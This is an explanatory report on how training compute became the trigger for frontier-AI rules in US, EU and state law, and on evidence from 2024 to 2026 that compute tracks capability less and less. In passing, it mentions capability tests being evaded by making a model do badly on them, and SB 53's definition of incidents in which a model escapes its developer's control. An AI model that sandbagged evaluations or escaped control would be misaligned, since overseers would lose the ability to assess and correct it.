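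## 2023 to 2025: How training compute became the trigger for AI rules

Bank regulators could test their ratios on decades of bank failures, but governments had almost no record of serious accidents to learn from when they began to write rules for advanced AI in 2023. They chose training compute as the way to pick out the few models that might be dangerous, mainly because a developer can calculate it easily and early.

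### How to estimate training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model learns by predicting text, which the developer splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

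training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

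6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 38% of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this estimate without seeing the model.

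There is no standard way to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter, because the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% error equals about seven weeks of growth.

The choice of which training stages to count can matter more. After the main run, or pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it on narrower data or rewarding it for good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In most cases they knew of, fine-tuning added about 1% to the total, and many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU and the American states decided to count later training as well. The choice makes no difference for the Llama model, since later training would have to use 1.6 times as much compute as pre-training to take it past California's threshold.

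### The thresholds in law

The main rules, in order, are:

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Report plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵, rebuttable | Notify the regulator, test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, and training cost above $100 million | Prevent severe harms, keep the ability to shut the model down | Vetoed September 2024 |
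| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish basic facts, report incidents; above $500 million in revenue, publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10²⁶ | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Applies from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

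President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first government measure to contain a compute threshold, according to the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers had to tell the government about any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require them to run these tests or protect the model, but Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies into doing both, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

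The order had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because researchers knew much less about how compute affects the abilities of specialised biology models. These models also need about 100 times less compute, so many more developers could cross any threshold low enough to be useful. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

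The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a lower threshold and imposes heavier duties. These duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of harm on a very large scale. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

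The developer can correct a false alarm by rebutting the presumption, which requires showing that its model does not pose systemic risk. To catch risky models that the threshold misses, the Commission can designate a model below it based on other criteria, such as number of parameters, training data, capabilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology develops.

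### California's two attempts

California's first bill, SB 1047, came closest to an ordinary safety requirement. Developers of the models it covered would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hold back any model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

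The bill applied only to models that exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about the cost of renting chips. A model could therefore have passed the compute threshold without being covered, and more models would have done so as computing became cheaper. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also feared that a threshold that could not incorporate other measures would come to cover routine models while missing small, efficiently trained ones with worrying capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point about smaller models when he vetoed the bill.

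A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a milder law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

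Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report with each new model that covers, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or silence employees who warn of them.

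Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they then apply. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and normally report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to these developers.

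The law therefore uses compute to determine which developers it covers, but large developers choose the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. They do not need California's approval for these thresholds. Banks have much less freedom with their internal models, which need a supervisor's approval.

The Legislature accepted that the compute threshold would miss some dangers. It acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need new legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

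### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was broader at first. The 2025 version also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the law applied to such a model once its compute cost more than $5 million. That rule would have covered some capable models trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

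The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such provision and follows California's definitions almost word for word. It sorts developers by revenue, while the original used their total spending on compute. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, will implement the law and can write detailed rules, but the attorney general enforces the law's main duties.

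Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds in July 2026, after its House of Representatives passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Such an audit could show whether a company follows its own framework, which the company's published summaries alone cannot establish.

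### How duties affect the choice of threshold

A regulator that requires only a report can accept many more false alarms than one that requires safeguards. Suppose 20 models lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and one of them is dangerous. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ catches the dangerous model along with 19 harmless ones. Those 19 false alarms cost $1.9 million in total if the rule requires a $100,000 report for each model, and $380 million if it requires tests and safeguards that cost $20 million per model.

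Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold. Yet the American order required only reports above 10²⁶, while the EU required tests and risk reduction above 10²⁵. This is partly because the EU wanted to cover the most advanced models of mid-2024, which lay between the two figures, while the American order was meant for the next generation. The EU's lower threshold is also easier to defend because developers can rebut the presumption.

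The state laws have no procedure for excusing a harmless model, but they mostly require publication, so the burden of a false alarm on a developer is fairly small. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this emphasis on transparency on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The larger problem is that these laws can miss a dangerous model. If it falls below 10²⁶ operations, its developer has no duty under them to report even serious incidents, and no official can designate the model for regulation as the European Commission could.

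### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models a regulator should look at, mainly because it tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with a lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. More people are also likely to depend on it, so its failures matter more.

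A developer also has a good estimate of the compute before a large training run starts, because it has to reserve the chips and money in advance. A compute threshold can therefore apply early enough for the developer to protect the model from theft during training, which would be too late if the law applied only after tests on the finished model. Cloud companies can help check the figure, because they know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and they can confirm this without revealing the developer's data or methods.

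Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a less capable model, so evasion reduces the danger. A capability test might be easier to evade, because a developer could make the model do badly on the test without reducing its abilities. Better methods let developers achieve the same results with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That fairly describes developers' motives, but the regulator still misses any model that falls below the threshold as a result.

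Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. In 2024, a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, so few universities or start-ups would have come near the higher threshold. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. The amount a dollar buys was doubling roughly every 2.1 years, and at that rate the $70 million run would cost about $13 million five years later. The revenue thresholds in the state laws protect small companies more directly.

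### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler also firmly limit what compute should be used to decide. Compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, but each link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and larger models have done worse at a few tasks. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

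They therefore recommend that regulators use a crude measure to trigger light, provisional duties and a more precise one for burdensome, lasting duties. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results should determine which safeguards the model needs. The developer may have to take some precautions as soon as the model crosses the threshold, especially against theft, but should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

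Heim and Koessler think capability tests would be a poor first filter because testers need a model to test, good tests take a lot of work, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. They also want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute. Small models can also discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright.

This two-stage design reduces false alarms, but it cannot catch a dangerous model that the first stage missed. If the compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models and the tests then detect 80% of those, the system finds 72%. The combined rule for banks that Buckmann and colleagues studied tended to miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, because it flagged a bank that fell below any one of three thresholds. The EU can also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP, so its system can still cover a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. Without a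 second route like this, the first threshold has to be low enough to miss very few dangerous models.

How the threshold should change over time is less clear. As training methods improve, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same capability. But the same improvements let smaller developers build such models, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should rise if models above it prove harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them.

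### Later support for the first-filter view

After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to advise California on governing AI. Their working group was less enthusiastic about compute but gave it the same role. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) considered thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's test results, and its effect on the world. They recommended choosing a threshold by first considering the rule's purpose, then how early a developer can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

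Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute alone. Different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and it doesn't measure how many people will use a model or for what. They thought that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an initial screen that is easy to apply. Test results and observed effects are closer to what most safety rules are meant to address, but the group did not think either was ready, because experts had not agreed on which tests to trust and a developer that releases its model for anyone to download may not know who uses it. The group praised the EU's more flexible arrangement, which includes a scientific panel that can warn the Commission about models the numerical criteria miss.

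They were less confident than Heim and Koessler that outsiders could verify compute. Other researchers may be able to repeat a capability test, but checking compute may require someone to monitor the chips. A cloud company could do this for its customers, but a developer that trains in its own data centres has no such independent monitor.

SB 53 followed part of this advice. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The revenue threshold fits the advice less well, because Bommasani and colleagues had warned against ordinary measures of company size. They argued that small firms can build powerful models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Under SB 53, a small company with a very large model must still report incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework.

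The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, had reached a similar conclusion in February 2025. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes compute as "at best" an initial filter, since it can miss small dangerous models and leave evaluators with too many large harmless ones to assess. Capability thresholds were already the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks. The Forum cites Heim and Koessler, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. Its members also have a stake in the choice, since capability thresholds leave more to their own tests and judgement.

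### Compute and the leverage ratio

Supporters of compute thresholds claim many of the practical advantages that Haldane and Madouros saw in simple capital rules. Training compute and the leverage ratio are both easy to calculate. Neither depends on an estimate of risk, so a bank cannot raise its leverage ratio by revising a borrower's probability of default, and a developer cannot lower its training compute by choosing an easier test.

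Outsiders can check a bank's leverage ratio more easily than a model's training compute. Banks publish audited accounts, so an investor can work out at least a rough ratio. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute, so outsiders often have to estimate it from what the developer has disclosed about the model or the chips.

Both measures depend on choices about what to count, and those choices can be disputed. Accounting rules determine whether a bank can offset some of its derivatives, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute used for fine-tuning or for producing artificial training data. These choices matter less for compute than for leverage as long as new models use several times as much compute as old ones. The large banks that failed in the crisis had leverage ratios only slightly below the survivors' on average, so a small change in accounting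 could move a bank across a threshold.

Training compute is more like a bank's total assets than its leverage ratio, because it measures only scale, while a leverage ratio also accounts for the bank's protection against losses. Bommasani and colleagues compare compute thresholds with the American rule that puts banks with at least $250 billion in assets under stricter supervision. That rule selects banks by size, and supervisors then judge their safety by other measures, including capital ratios. Heim and Koessler want capability tests and risk assessments to be used in the same way to judge the safety of AI models selected by compute.

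Researchers could test the leverage ratio by counting the failed banks it would have missed. Heim and Koessler had no comparable list of dangerous models, so their case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws and on how convenient compute is as a measure.

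## 2024 to 2026: How far training compute still tracks capability and danger

The case for compute thresholds rests on three links. More training compute should make a model more capable, a more capable model should be more dangerous, and a more dangerous model should do more harm even after its developer adds safeguards. Most of the evidence since 2024 concerns the first link. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this link made regulation easier when developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, because governments could track who was using the huge quantities of chips and electricity those runs needed.

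### Hooker's critique

Critics were already questioning the link between training compute and risk before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models, called compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that lawmakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She noted that no model then in use met the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In her view, the threshold reflected a belief about future models and did nothing about the harms of existing ones.

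Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on the essay, sets out much of the evidence. Its most striking examples are small models that outperform large ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters), which did better than Falcon 180B (180 billion), released seven months earlier.

Training compute, however, depends on the amount of training text as well as on model size. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the Llama model about 7 × 10²³. The Llama model is better and 22 times smaller, but it used only about five times less compute. In some other comparisons, the smaller model's advantage disappears when measured by compute. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B perform about equally well and took nearly the same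 amount of compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text.

The primer also cites research in which people removed a large share of a trained model's parameters without making it worse. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because the developer may have needed the full network to train the model.

### Compute and capability scores

A better test compares training compute with a broad measure of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, is at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

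Epoch's list includes eleven models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, which Meta developed between early 2023 and July 2024. For these models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of training compute is 0.97. Each tenfold increase in compute goes with a score about 12 points higher. If every developer's models followed this pattern, a compute threshold would work almost as well as a threshold based on the score itself.

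Other developers' models do not follow it. The fourth column of this table gives the score that each model would have if it followed the Llama pattern:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 120 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 132 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 119 | 133 |

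DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after the largest Llama model and scored higher with less than a tenth of the compute. Its score matched the Llama pattern's prediction for a model with about 14 times its compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3. The scores are uncertain by several points, but Epoch's 90% intervals for Falcon and DeepSeek-V3 both exclude the scores that the Llama pattern predicts from their compute.

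Compute therefore ranks models well when they come from one developer that uses similar methods throughout, but much less well when they come from different developers, as the models a regulator has to compare do.

### Why the same ability takes less compute

One reason is better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it gets some of the benefit of a very large model with much less computation. Researchers have also found better ways to adjust a model's parameters and to keep long training runs stable.

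Better data has a similar effect. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages from the text they collect, and some train a separate model to pick out pages likely to help. A model that learns more from each token needs fewer tokens to reach the same ability.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better model design separately. They took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a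 year.

These models used ten million times less compute than the American threshold, and their results may not hold for larger models. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text too. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, the same technique cuts the compute needed by about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. The true rate at the frontier could therefore be lower or higher than 1.9.

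Distillation, which developers use mostly to offer customers cheaper and faster models, also reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The small model learns from a larger one's answers, or from its probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than raw text. Google trained Gemma 2 9B this way in 2024. It took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 119.5 on Epoch's index, about 11 points above the Llama pattern, though better data and design probably account for part of that. A simple count of the smaller model's training compute omits the compute that went into the larger one.

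### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

All these improvements reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ.

Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and *r* is 3. Three years later it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the American states' threshold and the EU's.

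The result depends heavily on *r*, and estimates of *r* differ widely. One of the newest, from Patel and Han's September 2026 experiment, is 1.9. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
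|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

At every rate in the table, the compute needed for the ability drops below the American states' threshold almost at once, since it started exactly there. After three years, it is still above the EU's threshold only at the slowest rate. The fastest rate is hard to believe over such a long period, because it would mean that a single A100 chip could do in under three weeks what takes 10²⁶ operations now. But even a threefold yearly reduction changes who can build such a model. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024. If compute needs fell threefold a year and computation got cheaper at the rate they estimate, the same ability would cost about $1 million three years later.

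Even a rough estimate of *r* shows that a fixed threshold will go out of date. A regulator needs a fairly good estimate to decide when to change it, because the time until a tenth of the compute is enough ranges from seven months to more than three and a half years, depending on *r*.

### More computation when a model is used

Training compute also misses what happens after training. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, many developers have sold "reasoning models", which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Each token a model writes takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ for one of 100,000. The longer answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

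In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that inference scaling could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, because a model trained below a threshold can match one above it if its user uses enough computation on each question. He gives an example in which results kept improving as the computation per question rose by a factor of 10,000.

The effect has limits. Ord thinks a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more computation, because getting past the point where more thinking stops helping would first take a lot of research. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of thinking may be possible only on large clusters of chips, which a government could monitor.

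The computation used to run a model is difficult to include in a threshold because it depends on what each user does as well as on the model, and the developer cannot know the amount in advance. Ord suggests that a law might keep the threshold of 10²⁶ and add a smaller one for some other systems, but still regards the problem as a big challenge.

The highest score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of its four measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

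Epoch cannot say how much of the jump came from computation during use, because developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning at about the same time. In this kind of training, a model tries to solve problems and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. The laws of California, New York and Illinois count the operations used for this the same as any others, although reinforcement learning seems to have added much more ability per operation than more pretraining would have. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scores about 7 points higher than V3.

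### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses show

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses (prediction errors on unseen text) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69; at 40%, it is 0.92. The published losses show whether more compute raises capability by lowering this loss, as the scaling laws suggest.

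From 2023 to 2025, training compute mostly did not track capability or danger. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ very little, although the models came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. Nearly all of that gain must have come from later training and from computation when the models are used.

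Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and made the same point with pairs of models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

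The pattern changed in February 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analyses OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Under a standard scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute would have slowed the decline.

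The figures do not include how much compute each model used, so they can't be used to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks METR overlooked the simplest explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining runs for about two years and, when it solved the problem, applied two years of research and a backlog of unused chips at once. If that is right, part of the sudden improvement came from more compute, which would support the old link between compute and capability, and the recent rate of improvement won't last.

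Mowshowitz mentions that Ord suspects the break may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small sample of its own code, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the break.

Capability indexes did not speed up in the same way in 2026. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with a much lower loss may therefore gain less than expected when it has plenty of room to reason. The loss at first barely moved while scores rose quickly, and later fell quickly while scores continued on their earlier trend. A regulator who knew only how much compute went into pretraining would have misjudged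 the pace of progress in both periods.

### McCandlish's disclosure

Developers rarely say how much compute they use, but on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. According to his statement, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which brings it close to what the state laws count.

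McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less well than people expected, because better algorithms had produced many of the recent gains. Progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could therefore miss very capable models. Anthropic now supports a lower threshold.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the American states' threshold misses models at or near the frontier. Hooker's remark that no model in use met the 10²⁶ threshold looked like a temporary problem in 2024, when nobody had yet used that much compute on a model but the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. Two and a half years later, most of Anthropic's new models still fell below the threshold, but by then the reason was that Anthropic could build leading models with less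 compute.

McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not say which ones were below the threshold, so "most" leaves room for the largest to be above it. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong commenter, guessed in a reply to backslashN that many of Anthropic's Opus models were below 10²⁶ but that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. Fable 5 is the only Claude model from the first half of 2026 that Epoch lists as setting a new highest score. If Nesov's guess is right, the threshold would have covered the Claude model that set the record and missed others that scored nearly as high.

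Anthropic spends heavily on compute, even though the figures for its individual models are low. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $10 billion would pay for about 140 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the money evidently goes on other things, such as experiments and answering customers' requests, which a threshold based on the compute behind one model does not measure.

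### The largest runs and a threshold that moves

Supporters of compute thresholds have a reasonable reply to much of this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, conceded that small models sometimes beat larger ones but pointed out that the best language models had consistently used the most training compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest models. On this view, it doesn't matter if a smaller model later catches up with an older, larger one, as long as regulators examined the ability when it was new.

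Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 still links greater training compute to greater capability. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and larger than OpenAI's other models of the time, scored higher than any earlier model on Epoch's list that did not reason before answering. It scored lower than o3-mini, a small reasoning model released the month before, so more compute gave it an advantage only over earlier models of the same kind. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 6 points above the company's previous trend, while Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored only about 1 point above it. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, though price is only a rough guide to size and an even rougher one to training compute.

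If the largest training runs still tend to reach new capabilities first, a threshold can work by moving with them. But there are sensible reasons both to raise it and to lower it. A threshold of 10²⁶ has to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁷ in three years to keep covering only the largest runs, if those runs grow fourfold each year. It has to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ over the same period to keep covering models of the same ability, if the compute they need falls to a third each year. The higher threshold is then more than 1,700 times the lower one.

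The choice is more pressing because of how many models a regulator would have to deal with. If past trends continue, a median estimate of 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306), and 81 will exceed 10²⁶ (range 45 to 148). A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover far fewer, with a median of 14 to 16. These forecasts depend partly on outsiders' estimates of compute. If outsiders overestimated other developers' training runs as they did Anthropic's, the true numbers will be lower.

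A relative threshold keeps the regulator's work manageable and suits a rule meant to find new dangers early. It works poorly for known dangers. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous when larger models exist, but a rising threshold would stop covering it and every later model like it.

Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" another highly promising measure. It is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would count as about 1.1 × 10²⁷ in 2023 terms if efficiency had improved threefold a year. At Patel and Han's rate it would count as only 2.7 × 10²⁶, and at a tenfold rate as 4 × 10²⁸. The adjusted measure tracks capability more closely, but, much like a risk-weighted measure in banking, it depends on a number that someone has to estimate. That number would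 also have to differ between developers if Anthropic's methods are as far ahead as McCandlish believes.

### From capability to danger, and from danger to harm

Even if a regulator could measure a model's general capability perfectly, they would still not know how dangerous it was. The gains Epoch recorded are largest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A model's overall score may therefore rise because it has become much better at finding flaws in software, even if it is hardly any better at planning a laboratory experiment.

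Specialised models make the gap wider. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences can't write an essay or a program, so it would do badly on any general index, but it may be able to design a biological molecule that a much larger language model could not. Its abilities depend on which sequences its developers included, which a count of operations doesn't measure. The American executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for biology models. None of the later laws has such a threshold, and the EU's duties apply to general-purpose models.

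The Cohere primer uses this argument to question the analogy with thresholds in other fields. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight because evidence links it directly to risks to the child. In AI, the content of the training data, the setting in which people use a model and the developer's safety work all affect risk independently of compute. This is a fair criticism of a rule that treats compute as a measure of danger. It has less force against Heim and Koessler's proposal, in which regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine first.

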